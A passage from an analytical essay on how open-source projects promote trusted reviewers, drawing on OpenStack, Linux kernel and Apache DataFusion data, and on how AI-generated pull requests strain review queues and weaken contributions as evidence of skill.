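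A long wait protects a project even less if AI tools make it easy to produce the patches a contributor submits while waiting. In 2021 someone had to write Jia Tan's patches by hand. Lamb complained that AI tools had made a pull request to Apache DataFusion poor evidence of effort, and that is as true of a dishonest contributor's pull requests as of an honest beginner's.

### Promoting people sooner without trusting them with everything

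The problem at xz was more the power Jia Tan eventually received than the length of the wait. Jia Tan could change the code and publish it without anyone else's approval. Chromium would have required at least one other person to approve each change, and an Apache project needs three votes to publish a release. A second reviewer might still have missed carefully hidden code, but the attackers would have had to deceive two people at every stage.

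Slow promotion also carries a security risk, because it leaves a few people with too much code to read and makes any competent helper hard to refuse. An exhausted maintainer working alone has no colleague to ask whether a newcomer should be trusted. Lasse Collin, who maintained XZ Utils, needed more trusted colleagues, but the only serious candidate was an impostor.

Projects can reduce both risks by granting powers one at a time. A newcomer who has done well in shadow reviews could start approving changes in one directory after two or three months, with a second approval required for sensitive ones. The right to commit alone, publish releases or appoint other reviewers could come much later, and might depend on somebody having met the person. One project in the survey by Tan's team already judges nominees by work instead of time, requiring them to complete at least two tasks of medium difficulty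 and one hard one. The same approach would work for reviewing if a project counted the problems a candidate had caught.

Some projects use personal vouching as a quicker form of trust. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) describes one in which a maintainer must vouch for first-time contributors before they can open a pull request. After that, they can open as many as they like. Vouching can take minutes, but it only works if the maintainer has some reason to trust the person. It also grants much less than the commit right, because the contributor can propose changes but still can't approve them.

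Shortening the wait mostly gives a project a one-time gain in reviewers. If a project that promotes six people a year cuts the typical wait from twelve months to six, about three candidates will already have waited long enough and move up at once. After that, the project still promotes six a year. The annual number rises only if the shorter wait keeps people who would otherwise have left, or if the project finds and trains more candidates.

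## How much review a newly promoted person adds

A project that promotes six people to trusted reviewer may get very little more reviewing done. Some of the six have probably been reviewing for months already. Others have only an hour or two a week to spare, and a few will soon stop. The existing reviewers also have to train the new ones and settle disagreements with them.

Suppose a project has ten trusted reviewers who each review for six hours a week, or 60 hours in total. It promotes five people who can each spare two hours a week. This raises the number of reviewers by half but the hours of review by only a sixth. If the original ten each spend half an hour of their weekly review time answering the newcomers' questions, the project loses half of that gain for as long as the questions last.

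Maintainers' hours also vary. *Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure* (2024) describes maintainers, many of them unpaid, who fit the work around the rest of their lives and prioritize security problems. Some listed maintainers contribute no hours. Pinheiro and Meirelles, in *Understanding Group Maintainership Model in the Linux Kernel Development*, report 367 kernel subsystems that have no maintainer or whose maintainer has never been active in the code's history, though many of these may contain only obsolete code.

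### Before and after promotion in OpenStack

The most direct evidence of what people do after promotion comes from OpenStack, open-source software for running cloud data centres. More than 500 companies have taken part in the project. Any reviewer can vote −1, 0 or +1 on a change. OpenStack's trusted reviewers, called core reviewers, can also vote +2, which allows the change to go in, or −2, which blocks it. "Core" here refers to their reviewing role, not to writing 80% of the commits.

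*Reviewing Career Paths of the OpenStack Developers* (van Wesel, Lin and colleagues, 2017) tracks how people moved between these ranks. It divides the project's history from 2010 to 2016 into periods of about six months and classifies each contributor in each period as a developer (who only wrote code), a reviewer or a core reviewer.

Only 3% of developers who began by just writing code became reviewers, and 37% of those became core reviewers, so about 1% reached the top rank. The researchers suspect that developers and reviewers are largely separate groups. If so, a project that needs reviewers should look first at people who already comment on others' changes, even if they write little code.

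Promotion in OpenStack was often quick. Of the 835 people who were ever core reviewers, 207 reached that rank with no activity in the period before and another 261 after contributing for one period, together 56% of the total. These waits were shorter than most of those for commit rights in other projects, perhaps because companies assigned experienced engineers to OpenStack and wanted them to have the rank.

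People did more reviews after they became core reviewers, whether or not they worked on OpenStack full-time. The researchers tested the increase statistically but did not report how many more reviews people did. Activity was highest in the period of the promotion, so a new core reviewer's first few months are a poor guide to how much they will review in later years. The promotion may not be the only cause of the increase, since an employer who wants an engineer to become a core reviewer may also give that engineer more time to review.

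Even a small rise in the number of changes someone reviews after promotion can matter a lot to a project. Suppose someone reviews 10 changes a week before promotion and 12 afterwards. All 12 reviews can now end in an approval that counts, which is a large gain if changes were waiting for someone with the power to approve them. The project gains only two reviews a week if changes were waiting for anyone to read them.

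About 18% of the 264 full-time core reviewers later stopped, as did about 38% of the 571 others, and few came back after a break. These are shares over the whole study, not annual rates. Someone promoted in 2011 had about five years in which to stop, while someone promoted in 2015 had about one. More of the 835 will have stopped after the records ended.

Dividing the share of promoted people who have stopped by the number of years understates the yearly loss. If a project promotes the same number of people at the start of each year and loses 13.5% of those remaining every year, about 38% of everyone it promoted will have stopped after six years. Dividing 38% by six gives about 6% a year, less than half the true rate.

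Those who did leave tended to leave early. More than half of the non-full-time leavers had stopped within two periods, or about a year. It took three periods for half of the full-time leavers to stop, but the difference was not statistically significant. "Full-time" here means making at least nine commits between two releases, so an engineer paid to review all day who wrote little code would count as non-full-time.

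### Four maintainers for twice the output

Reviewers who share the same code have to coordinate. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *On the Scalability of Linux Kernel Maintainers' Work*, estimated how much this costs, using monthly records from April 2009 onwards of who maintained each file in seven large parts of the kernel. They measured a maintainer's output by the number of files the person maintained, the number of commits to those files, and the number of people who wrote them. After allowing for differences between individual maintainers and between parts of the kernel, they fitted a relationship of this form:

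output per maintainer = c × nᵅ

total output = n × c × nᵅ = c × n¹⁺ᵅ

Here n is the number of maintainers who share a file, and c is the amount one maintainer would handle alone. If α were zero, each added maintainer would contribute as much as the first, and if it were −1, adding maintainers would not increase total output. The estimates of α were −0.41 for files, −0.54 for commits and −0.59 for authors. The researchers round these to −0.5, which means total output grows with the square root of the number of maintainers.

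For a maintainer who handles 40 commits a month alone, the rounded formula gives these results:

| Maintainers sharing the files | Commits a month in total | Added by the latest maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 57 | 17 |
| 3 | 69 | 13 |
| 4 | 80 | 11 |
| 9 | 120 | 7 |

It takes four maintainers to double the output of one. With the unrounded estimates, doubling takes about 3.2 maintainers if output is measured in files, 4.5 in commits and 5.4 in authors.

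These figures probably understate what an active new reviewer can do in an overloaded area. The researchers divided each file's commits equally among its listed maintainers. If a file received six commits and had three maintainers, each got credit for two, even if one person had done all the work. Listed maintainers who did nothing therefore lowered the average.

The method also measures how much work arrived, which may be less than maintainers could have handled. If a driver gets 12 commits a month and a second maintainer joins, each gets credit for six. The formula would put the second person's contribution at zero, though both might have been able to handle 30. On the other hand, busy files tend to attract more maintainers, so some of the extra output credited to added people would have come anyway. The data also omit rejected patches and mailing-list discussions, which take maintainers'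 time too.

The square root is therefore more useful as a warning than as a planning rule, and it applies only to people who share the same files. Four people who each maintain a separate driver have much less to coordinate, though none of them has anyone to cover for them during a holiday. When two people read the same patch, the second reading can improve quality by catching a bug the first one missed, but it doesn't increase the number of patches the pair gets through.

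### New maintainers and the busiest ones

Zhou and colleagues found no sign that the average kernel maintainer's workload was growing. The number of maintainers had risen faster than the number of commits or authors. But the work was very unevenly spread. In the part of the kernel that contains drivers, the average maintainer was responsible for 4.9 commits a month and the median maintainer for 0.4. About a tenth of the maintainers there did 80% of the work, while in memory management about 80% of the maintainers did that share.

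Sound drivers show how a project can add many maintainers without relieving the busiest ones. The number of sound maintainers rose from 19 in 2009 to 58 in 2016, and the average workload fell. Yet Jaroslav Kysela and Takashi Iwai, who maintained the whole sound subsystem, were by far the most productive. If each small driver gets its own maintainer but every patch still goes through the same two people, those two have as many patches to pass on as before. The new maintainers lighten that work only if they review well enough that the two can read less of each patch themselves.

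### Commit rights for regular contributors

The developers of i915, the kernel's driver for Intel graphics chips, tried to reduce the load on its maintainers. In *One Decade of Commit Rights in DRM* (2025), named for the kernel's graphics subsystem, the Direct Rendering Manager, Simona Vetter recalls giving up the search for more co-maintainers in late 2015 and giving ten people commit rights instead. By early 2017, 19 people had commit rights, and authors were committing 70% of the driver's patches themselves, according to the written version of Vetter's talk *Maintainers Don't Scale* (2017). Elsewhere in the kernel, contributors normally had to wait for a maintainer to apply their patches.

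Nobody could push an unreviewed patch to the i915 driver, and breaking the rules was a quick way to lose commit rights, according to Jani Nikula, one of its maintainers (*community management/subsystem governance*, 2018). The driver was taking in just under eight commits a day at the time.

*Scaling open source communities* (Tan, Zhou and Fitzgerald, 2020) examines how the arrangement affected the pressure on the driver's maintainers, delays, the complexity of the review process and quality control. It finds that the maintainers' burden fell significantly and that the arrangement could accommodate more committers. *Ask for your comment for our research* (Tan, 2018), which summarizes an earlier draft, adds that the busiest maintainer did a smaller share of the reviewing and that reviews came sooner. *Maintainers Don't Scale* (Vetter, 2016) reports that there was "now suddenly a bored maintainer".

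Much of this relief seems to have come from removing the maintainers from decisions they didn't need to make. For years they had reviewed only a small minority of patches, because contributors reviewed one another's work. But whenever an author and a reviewer couldn't agree, people asked a maintainer to decide or to merge the patch as it was. Vetter writes that this stopped once regular contributors had commit rights, because they no longer had an excuse to involve a maintainer.

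The new committers were also already reviewing patches. *doc: how to become a drm-intel committer* proposes guidelines for the driver that list at least 25 substantial patches and 25 in-depth reviews in the past year as good signs in a candidate. Someone with that many reviews has been doing one about every two weeks. Promotion lets that person commit patches as well as review them, but most of the reviewing would have happened without it.

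Other subsystems may find the results hard to copy. Most of the driver's patches and reviews came from paid Intel developers, and Nikula wrote that relying on outsiders for reviews would have forced the project to slow down drastically or loosen its rules. Alexandre Belloni, a kernel developer at another company, suspected that colleagues were reviewing each other's work too leniently. Nikula denied it and was confident that nobody could find an unreviewed commit.

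Another participant in that discussion objected that shared commit rights wouldn't "make people appear who deeply care" about neglected code. Vetter replied that shared rights also worked in a loosely connected group of graphics developers. The requirements for commit rights are lower in that group's repository, drm-misc. According to *Commit Access*, five to ten substantial merged patches are usually enough for someone who is active in discussions.

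The researchers recommend the model for overloaded subsystems that have trustworthy candidates. They also stress thorough testing before a commit, strict review, and tools that simplify the work and reduce errors. Their evidence comes from one well-funded driver, so it shows that sharing commit rights can work when a project already has plenty of reviewers. It is much weaker evidence for what happens when reviewers are scarce.

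### What maintainers can hand over

Memory management does seem to be short of reviewers. *Learning From Developers* (Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) sampled 228 threads from the memory management mailing list in 2024, containing 1,633 proposed patches. Of those patches, 53.2% had no review and 23.2% had a response from a maintainer. If a maintainer's response counts as a review, other developers alone reviewed the remaining 23.6%, slightly more than the maintainers did.

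The shortage dates back to at least 2015, and more than half of the patches sampled from each year since then had no reply. The list's traffic nearly tripled, from 17,108 emails in 2015 to 49,855 in 2025, so people were probably answering far more patches than before, though not enough to reduce the share that went unanswered.

The 53.2% may somewhat understate how many patches get reviewed. The average thread contained about seven patches, and a reviewer who approves a whole series in one email can leave most of them without a reply of their own. Nearly 70% of the threads got an answer within five hours. But threads that got any response had a median of nearly 11 replies, so a new reviewer who wants to see a patch through has to stay for the whole conversation.

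The researchers also found that just 21.5% of patches needed something that only a maintainer can do, such as merging a patch into the subsystem's code or dropping one. In principle, then, other people could do most of the work, and maintainers wouldn't have to read every patch.

There is a lot of room for delegation, but handing out more commit rights would do little by itself, because more than half of the patches went without a review even though anyone on the list could have written one. Lin and colleagues conclude that the subsystem lacks experts, and suggest that most developers don't feel confident reviewing complex patches outside their own area. One maintainer sent at least 13.7% of all the maintainers' replies.

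The 21.5% is also a share of patches, not of working time. Merging a simple patch might take minutes, while sorting out two conflicting ones could take a day. The share would probably rise if more patches were reviewed. If the patches that needed a maintainer were all among the 46.8% that someone had reviewed, maintainers had work of their own on about 46% of reviewed patches. If new reviewers covered every patch and that proportion stayed the same, the share of all patches needing maintainer-only work would more than double, from 21.5% to about 46%. Sharing commit rights, as i915 did, would then help much more.

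### Paying for training

Training a new reviewer takes time from experienced reviewers, who are already in short supply. None of these researchers measured how much time it takes. Suppose an experienced reviewer spends three hours a week for 12 weeks training a candidate, a total of 36 hours, and the candidate then reviews for four hours a week. If an hour of the new reviewer's time is worth as much as an hour of the trainer's, the project recovers the 36 hours in nine weeks.

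But some candidates never become reviewers. If only one in three does, the project spends 108 hours on training for each new reviewer, which takes 27 weeks to recover. A reviewer who stops after six months has contributed 104 hours, so the project loses time overall. One who stays for a year contributes 208 hours, a net gain of 100. How long reviewers stay can therefore matter as much as how many a project promotes, and many of the OpenStack reviewers who left did so within a year.

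A trainer with ten hours a week for reviewing loses three of them for three months, during which the queue grows. Maintainers who are already behind may reasonably feel that they can't spare the time. In *Maintainers Don't Scale*, Vetter admits that giving regular contributors commit rights took a lot of mentoring, documentation and automation, but thinks that maintainers who complain of too little time for review and also say they can't trust anyone else "aren't really doing their jobs".

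Projects can reduce the extra work of training people by using changes that need reviewing anyway, as Chromium's shadow reviews do. Pinheiro and Meirelles pass on similar advice from the i915 research, which recommends training possible committers early and making reviewing a routine part of every developer's work. Ordinary reviews also teach people about the code. Vetter thinks that after a good review, at least two people should fully understand code that perhaps only its author understood at first.

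### Do larger teams do better work?

Researchers disagree about whether each person gets more done or less in a larger open-source team. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2019) compares two studies with opposite results. Both studies measure commits, so they are only indirect evidence about reviewing.

Scholtes and colleagues found that commits per active developer scaled with team size to the power of −0.24, so doubling a team would cut each active developer's output by about 15%. Sornette and colleagues found that total commits in a five-day window rose with the number of active developers to the power of about 4/3. Doubling the number of active developers would then multiply commits by about 2.5, or about 26% more per person.

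Both teams may be right, because they studied projects of different sizes. Scholtes's team chose popular projects with more than 50 active developers. Sornette's team sampled projects at random, most of them small, and found that the advantage faded once more than 30 to 50 people were active at a time. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a busy week before a release brings more developers as well as more commits.

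Maillart and Sornette, defending Sornette's earlier result, argue that averages are misleading when a few people do most of the work. A larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally productive. The same could be true of reviewers: a project that promotes ten people may get a few reviews a month from nine of them and more than a hundred from the tenth. Charles Keepax, for example, reviewed 310 kernel commits in 70 days. The project's gain would then depend mostly on whether it happened to promote someone like him.

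People who argue that having more maintainers improves quality usually cite Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption software OpenSSL that exposed a large share of the most visited websites in 2014. The bug had gone unnoticed for more than two years, and researchers partly blame the small number of people maintaining the code. In *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software*, Champion and Hill (2024) expected to find the same pattern in Debian, a Linux distribution whose volunteers prepare thousands of programs, called packages, for its users.

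They found the opposite. They called a package underproduced if it ranked lower for quality than for importance, and counted how many people had uploaded new versions of it, leaving out uploads by outsiders who had stepped in. Each additional uploader was associated with 19.7% higher odds of underproduction, after adjusting for the package's age, its programming language and several other factors. If a package with one uploader had a 20% chance of being underproduced, an otherwise similar one with four would have a 30% chance. Having an official team made no significant difference.

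More people could harm a package if each assumes that someone else will deal with a bug. Champion and Hill suggest that the best case may be a single dedicated person who looks after few other packages. But the cause could easily run the other way, since a package in trouble attracts people who want to rescue it. Important packages probably attract more helpers too. Importance is half of the definition of underproduction, so a package can look worse on this measure just because more people depend on it.

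The count also covers a package's whole history, so five people who worked on it one after another count the same as five who worked together. And uploading a package is different from reviewing someone else's change to it, so the result isn't evidence that a second reviewer makes code worse.

Champion and Hill compared packages at one point in time, so they couldn't tell whether the extra people arrived before or after the trouble. A better test would follow packages over several years and compare those that gained an uploader with similarly troubled ones that didn't.

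## What AI-written contributions do to the ladder

AI tools let almost anyone produce a plausible change to a program they barely know. As a result, trusted reviewers have more changes to read, and each change is weaker evidence that its author would make a good reviewer.

### More changes

Developers merged about 25 million pull requests on GitHub in January 2023, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. GitHub's *Octoverse* gives an average of 43.2 million a month for 2025, up 23% from the year before. By mid-2026 the monthly figure had passed 90 million.

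Much of the recent growth comes from AI agents, programs that can write a change and open the pull request with little human help. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports GitHub's count of pull requests that began with an agent's draft. There were 110 million in September 2026, roughly six times as many as in March, and their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%. Those figures imply the following totals:

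| | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Started by an agent | 18 million | 110 million |
| All others | 90 million | at most 165 million |
| Total | 108 million | at most 275 million |

Claw Times, repeating third-hand figures from The Information, puts the number of pull requests from agents at about 4 million in September 2025, which would be a more than 25-fold rise in a year. Pull requests that people started also increased, and AI tools probably helped with many of those.

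These totals cover the whole site, including personal projects whose owners merge their own work, so they are a poor guide to the review queue at any one open-source project. aiworld.eu found that human-written contributions to critical open-source projects rose from about 300,000 to 400,000 within a few months, then fell for two months in a row from March 2026.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of pull requests that 294 popular open-source projects received in 2025 with the number expected if the trend in weekly data from 2023 and 2024 had continued. The projects received 6.8% more than expected, or about 520 extra a week. That is an average of fewer than two per project, and Kibana, a data dashboard from the company Elastic, may account for a good part of the increase, since its pull requests rose from 364 a week in 2024 to 545 in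 2025.

People who contributed more than once sent about 497 of the 520 extra pull requests. One-time contributors sent 6% more pull requests than projected, but their merge rate was about 41%, 18% below the projected 50%. As a result, they got roughly 13% fewer pull requests merged than projected. This decline affects the first step of the ladder, since most people start by getting a first change merged.

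The researchers couldn't see who used AI, so something else that changed in 2025 may explain part of the result. Their data also end before the steepest growth in agents' output.

### What maintainers report

In the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* (October 2026), 59% of maintainers reported that contributions were growing, as did 69% of those in large projects (more than 50 contributors). Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated work. In large projects, the estimate was 31%.

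Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that the 25% is a guess by 111 of the survey's respondents. The foundation recruited all 234 respondents through its own newsletters and social media and through partners such as Red Hat, which sponsored the work. People who had problems with AI slop were probably more likely to answer.

In large projects, 64% of maintainers said reviews now take longer. Carter, in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, attributes this to submissions that look clean at first but lack proper tests or don't fit the rest of the software. Burnout was the top concern in these projects (63%), just ahead of quality (60%).

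The survey may also help explain why queues grow even when everyone has the same tools. Respondents estimated that AI cuts the time they spend writing code by 52%, and those who review with it estimated a saving of more than 40% (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). If people kept working the same hours, contributors could write about 2.1 times as many changes and reviewers could read about 1.7 times as many. A queue that was previously in balance would then receive about 25% more changes than reviewers could handle. These figures are based on people's own estimates and use the low end of the reported saving for review, but it is plausible that AI speeds up writing more than reviewing.

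### What a change used to show

Before AI coding tools, a stranger who sent in a working patch had usually read the surrounding code, got the program to build and spent at least an evening on it. The maintainer could reasonably conclude that this person cared about the project and understood some of it. Economists call such a patch a costly signal, and it is convincing because people who don't care rarely do that much work.

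Even the mistakes in newcomers' patches were useful to mentors. In the mailing-list discussions that Afroz and colleagues studied, one mentor said they could once see from a patch what had confused its author and which design decisions had been difficult. "Now these gaps are smeared by LLM", the mentor wrote. Another had enjoyed correcting first attempts because they were a genuine effort to learn, but now felt like an unpaid tester for robots.

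Without this evidence, maintainers need more time to find each future reviewer, even if just as many good candidates arrive. Suppose a project used to get first patches from 100 newcomers a year, 20 of whom would stay if someone helped them. At two hours of feedback per newcomer, the project spent 200 hours a year, or ten hours for each person who stayed. If 300 newcomers now send patches that look equally good and the same 20 would stay, that triples to 30 hours. The maintainers can spend the extra time, give each newcomer less feedback, or choose whom to help on some other basis.

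Conversation is also weaker evidence now, because a contributor can paste a reviewer's question into a chatbot and send back the answer. The mailing-list messages that predicted promotion in Gharehyazie and colleagues' study date from 2012 or earlier, when a person had to write every one.

Some people also send patches for reasons unrelated to the project. In several of the accounts that Afroz and colleagues collected, people blame a hard job market, in which a busy GitHub profile looks good on a CV. One Reddit commenter suspected that some people were building realistic profiles for later attacks on software that others depend on. This is only one person's suspicion, but the xz Utils attacker did first build a good record as a contributor.

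### Apache DataFusion

Apache DataFusion, a query engine that other software uses to search and process data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled between June and October.

One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some had submitted over 500. Lamb infers that nobody had paid much attention to most of these, and that he was spending more effort reading them than the contributors had spent making them. He thinks most of the people involved mean well. A prompt such as "find and fix bugs in open source projects" isn't obviously malicious.

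The surge in contributions also used up computing time. DataFusion used to test every contributor's changes on machines it shares with other Apache projects, but on some days in the autumn a test took more than seven hours to start. The project now runs these tests on the contributors' own GitHub allowance, which brought the time for its own tests back down to minutes.

DataFusion made three other changes:

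- People without the commit right may have only three pull requests open at once, not counting drafts.
- The project asks AI agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and closes those without it sooner.
- A script labels "prolific authors", and maintainers close their pull requests much more readily if review comments go unanswered or the reply is clearly unedited AI output.

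Lamb also asks for changes far more often, including on pull requests that someone else has approved. An approval sometimes seems to rest only on an AI agent's review. In one case, Lamb's requests cut a change from more than 1,200 lines to 191. The shorter version was much easier to understand, but it took several rounds of review by a senior reviewer.

The change in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) that matters most for promotion is whom Lamb helps first. He used to put newcomers first, because DataFusion needed people to write code and teaching them was an investment in the community. Now the project gets far more code than it can review. Existing contributors often wait weeks for him, and large efforts, such as better planning of complex queries, have slowed down.

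He therefore gives priority to people who use the software, then to those who have contributed before. After that, he favors pull requests that other contributors have approved, and those from GitHub accounts that are over a year old and have a reasonable record elsewhere. He argues that users know which changes would be useful, can judge what their AI agent has produced, and have a reason to keep working on a change until it is right.

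Lamb's rule replaces a signal that AI has made easy to produce with one that is still fairly hard to produce. Someone who runs DataFusion at work can describe the query that failed and test whether the fix helped. The rule suits a query engine because few people install one out of curiosity. It would be much less useful to Chromium, since almost anyone can truthfully claim to use a browser.

### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

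Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, counted pull requests that maintainers had marked as AI slop. They searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull requests with a title or label that mentioned slop, AI spam or something similar. One of the researchers removed 173 false matches by hand, such as those where "slop" meant something else, which left 1,786 pull requests.

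The earliest contribution that maintainers flagged as "slop" dates from July 2024. They flagged only a handful a month until late summer 2025, then 50 of those opened in October. The count reached 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, and stayed near that level in June and July. Some of the growth may reflect wider use of the word.

Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged pull requests, and most of those had fewer than five. Hugging Face's Transformers (a library for running AI models) and Click (a Python tool for building command-line programs) accounted for 42% of all flagged pull requests. The true number of bad pull requests is higher, because many maintainers close them without labelling them. Still, the study gives no sign that most projects have DataFusion's problem.

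Projects merged 11 of the 1,786 flagged pull requests, or 0.6%. That rate is weak evidence about AI-written code in general, because maintainers usually apply the label after deciding to reject a pull request. Half of the rejected pull requests were closed within about six and a half hours, so maintainers often decided quickly. They couldn't have judged by size, because the median flagged pull request had one commit and changed two files, the same as in a large study from before AI coding tools.

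Contributors disclosed their use of AI up front in 13.9% of cases, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. In the Linux Foundation's survey, by contrast, only about one in five contributors said they never mention it. The two groups are very different. People who read the foundation's newsletters are probably more conscientious than average, and contributors who explain how they used AI may be less likely to get the label.

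These were the most common reasons maintainers gave for flagging or closing a pull request, which could have more than one:

| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| The changes made no sense | 122 |
| It looked AI-generated | 117 |
| The change was pointless | 92 |
| Ignored the contribution guidelines | 88 |
| The author's profile | 82 |
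| Duplicated another open pull request | 76 |

Transformers and Click account for 339 of the 439 unexplained cases. The researchers suspect fatigue, though a policy of not replying would look the same. Either way, a beginner whose honest attempt is among these cases learns nothing from it.

The judgements about looks and profiles are the most worrying for newcomers. At Transformers, a bot flags pull requests partly because the author's GitHub account is new. This criterion can count against any beginner, and an attacker can get around it by letting an account age. About 4% of authors protested, and some said they hadn't used AI. The researchers didn't check these claims, so we don't know how many of the 1,786 contributions were honest human work.

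### Three pull requests at a time

DataFusion's limit relies on a feature that GitHub (2026) introduced in June. A project sets how many pull requests each person without the commit right may have open. Anyone who reaches the limit must close one or get one merged before opening another. Pull requests from a person's AI agent count towards that person's limit. Since August, an organisation can apply one limit to all its repositories (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

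A limit slows good contributors down only when reviews are slow. Someone who always keeps three pull requests open can get through at most 3 ÷ w a week, where w is the average number of weeks before the project merges or closes one:

| Average wait | Most pull requests in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 156 |
| 4 weeks | 39 |
| 8 weeks | about 20 |
| 12 weeks | 13 |

The student at Apache Pluto sent nearly five patches a month. With a limit of three open patches at a time, he could have kept that up only if committers dealt with each one in under three weeks. Under the same limit, nobody could reach the 25 substantial patches a year that maintainers of Intel's graphics driver look for if each patch waited eight weeks. Newcomers to DataFusion will probably wait longest, because Lamb now reads their work last.

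Projects can soften this with a bypass list, which exempts trusted contributors from the limit without giving them the commit right. In effect, the list adds a low rung to the ladder. GitHub plans to let people clear the limit automatically on evidence such as an earlier merged pull request, the age of their account or membership of an organisation. That would save maintainers work, but a first merged change, which is now easier to produce, would then also earn its author an exemption from the limit.

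The limits don't apply to reviewing. A newcomer at DataFusion who has used up three slots can still comment on the hundreds of other open pull requests. If the comments catch real problems, they save the maintainers time and are better evidence of reviewing skill than more patches would be. AI tools can write review comments too, so a maintainer would have to check whether the problems were real.

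Limits may also help to keep existing reviewers. In an announcement promoting the feature, GitHub quotes Nicholas Tindle of the AutoGPT project, who said the feature had "helped us want to review pull requests again". If this effect is common, it is valuable, because a project that loses an experienced reviewer to burnout may need a year or more to replace them.

Other defences do more harm to the supply of reviewers. Afroz and colleagues learned from the mentors' mailing list that one organisation had stopped assigning beginners' tasks and another had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years. Several groups within the Python community were taking a year off from mentoring because of burnout. In Ouf and Guizani's study, newcomers with mentors were the most likely to reach the core, so these groups are giving up one of the better ways to find successors. The damage takes time to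 appear because a project that turns beginners away this year still has the candidates it recruited last year.

Afroz and colleagues also asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each of 11 responses. Stricter automatic testing was the most popular, at 73%, followed by closing obviously bad submissions without review, at 71%. Sharing the work of sorting submissions more widely, by rotating roles or inviting community members to help, came last at 34%. It is the only response that directly brings more people into the work, and it needs volunteers with the time and skill.

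Lamb admits that his priorities create "a chicken-and-egg problem" for people without a track record, but he says motivated contributors will find a way around it. Some surely will, and the Pluto student might well have qualified as a user, since he was building a prototype on top of the software. Students and hobbyists who don't need the software are more likely to give up. Projects that follow Lamb's plan may therefore draw more of their future reviewers from companies that depend on the software. Those people are often good candidates, but they leave the project when they change jobs or their employer changes plans.

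### When the patches are good

Not every maintainer is overwhelmed by AI-written contributions. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests he receives. He maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminals, the windows in which people type commands. The early AI-written fixes he saw hid a bug's symptoms without fixing the cause. He says they have improved over the past year and are now "pretty much landing in the right ballpark".

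Users who used to send him a complaint now send a detailed pull request, which he treats as proof of a real problem and a start on solving it. First attempts often aren't ready to merge, and he runs two AI review tools on each one before he reads it closely. If the contributor disappears, he can finish an important fix himself.

De Icaza and Lamb disagree less than they appear to in their posts. Most of de Icaza's contributors ran into a problem while using his library, SwiftTerm, and Lamb wants to hear from people like that. SwiftTerm is also small enough for one person to make the decisions. De Icaza sympathises with larger projects and concedes that his way of reviewing is hard to scale when a few maintainers are already overloaded.

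The experience of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, also suggests that the quality problem can be temporary. In January 2026 it stopped paying rewards for security bug reports, after AI-generated reports had reduced the share of valid reports from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. By April its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that the slop had stopped and that he was getting more and more "really good security reports", almost all written with AI's help, as Zorz recounts. Better models and the end of the rewards may both have contributed to the improvement.

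Better AI tools would reduce the amount of slop, but they make it harder to judge contributors. While AI code was poor, a good patch still set its author apart. When a beginner's agent writes patches as clean as a committer's, maintainers can't tell from the patch alone which of the two understands the program. Good patches also take time to review, because maintainers can't dismiss them quickly.

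Strict AI rules can also remove evidence about contributors. De Icaza offered a small, tested bug fix to the game engine Godot and disclosed how he had used AI. The project rejected it under its AI policy. He argues that such policies punish honest contributors and lead others to keep quiet about using AI. If he is right, maintainers know less about how a candidate works, which they need to know before they promote anyone.

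### Whether contributors still learn

A future reviewer has to learn the code, and people disagree about whether AI helps. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) credits AI with helping contributors understand unfamiliar programs and make their first contributions sooner. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 71% of maintainers agreed that AI makes starting easier. Lamb thinks someone who wants to learn programming now gets more from an AI tool than from an overworked maintainer's feedback.

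Newcomers who start sooner don't necessarily learn more, though. Lamb also doubts that people learn anything when they pass his comments to an AI agent and send back its reply. In the survey, more maintainers said that newcomers need extra mentoring than said they need less. That may be because newcomers understand less than they used to, or only because they now arrive at an earlier stage.

These are opinions, and none of these sources tested what contributors knew. How much contributors learn probably depends on how they use the tool. Someone who asks an agent why a function takes a lock, then checks the explanation against the code, may learn the program faster than earlier newcomers did. Another person could ask for a finished fix and send in the same patch without reading the code. The developers whom Zhou and Mockus saw improve for three years were doing the tasks themselves.

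A project can learn more about what contributors understand by asking them. In Afroz and colleagues' survey, 67% of practitioners said they were likely to require contributors to show that they understand what they submit. A reviewer might ask what else the author tried, or what would break if a particular line were missing. A contributor can have an AI agent answer such questions, so a live conversation is a better test than a written reply. Chromium's web applications owners prefer to discuss shadow reviews in person. Doing a shadow review on a call would test the candidate's own knowledge most directly.

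It is also too early to know what kind of reviewers newcomers who rely on AI will become. DataFusion's surge of first-time contributors began in the summer of 2026, and promotion typically takes between four months and a year, so few of them could have become committers by December. Later records may not answer the question either, because so few authors disclose that they used AI. A researcher looking back in 2028 will struggle to tell which new committers learned with it, which learned without it and which let it do the work.

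## Whether the number of reviewers can grow as fast as AI output

Trusted reviewers train most of their successors, so a project with more reviewers can promote more people. In principle, the number of reviewers could grow at an increasing rate, as AI output has. A simple model shows how many new reviewers each existing one would have to train for that to happen.

### An equation for growth

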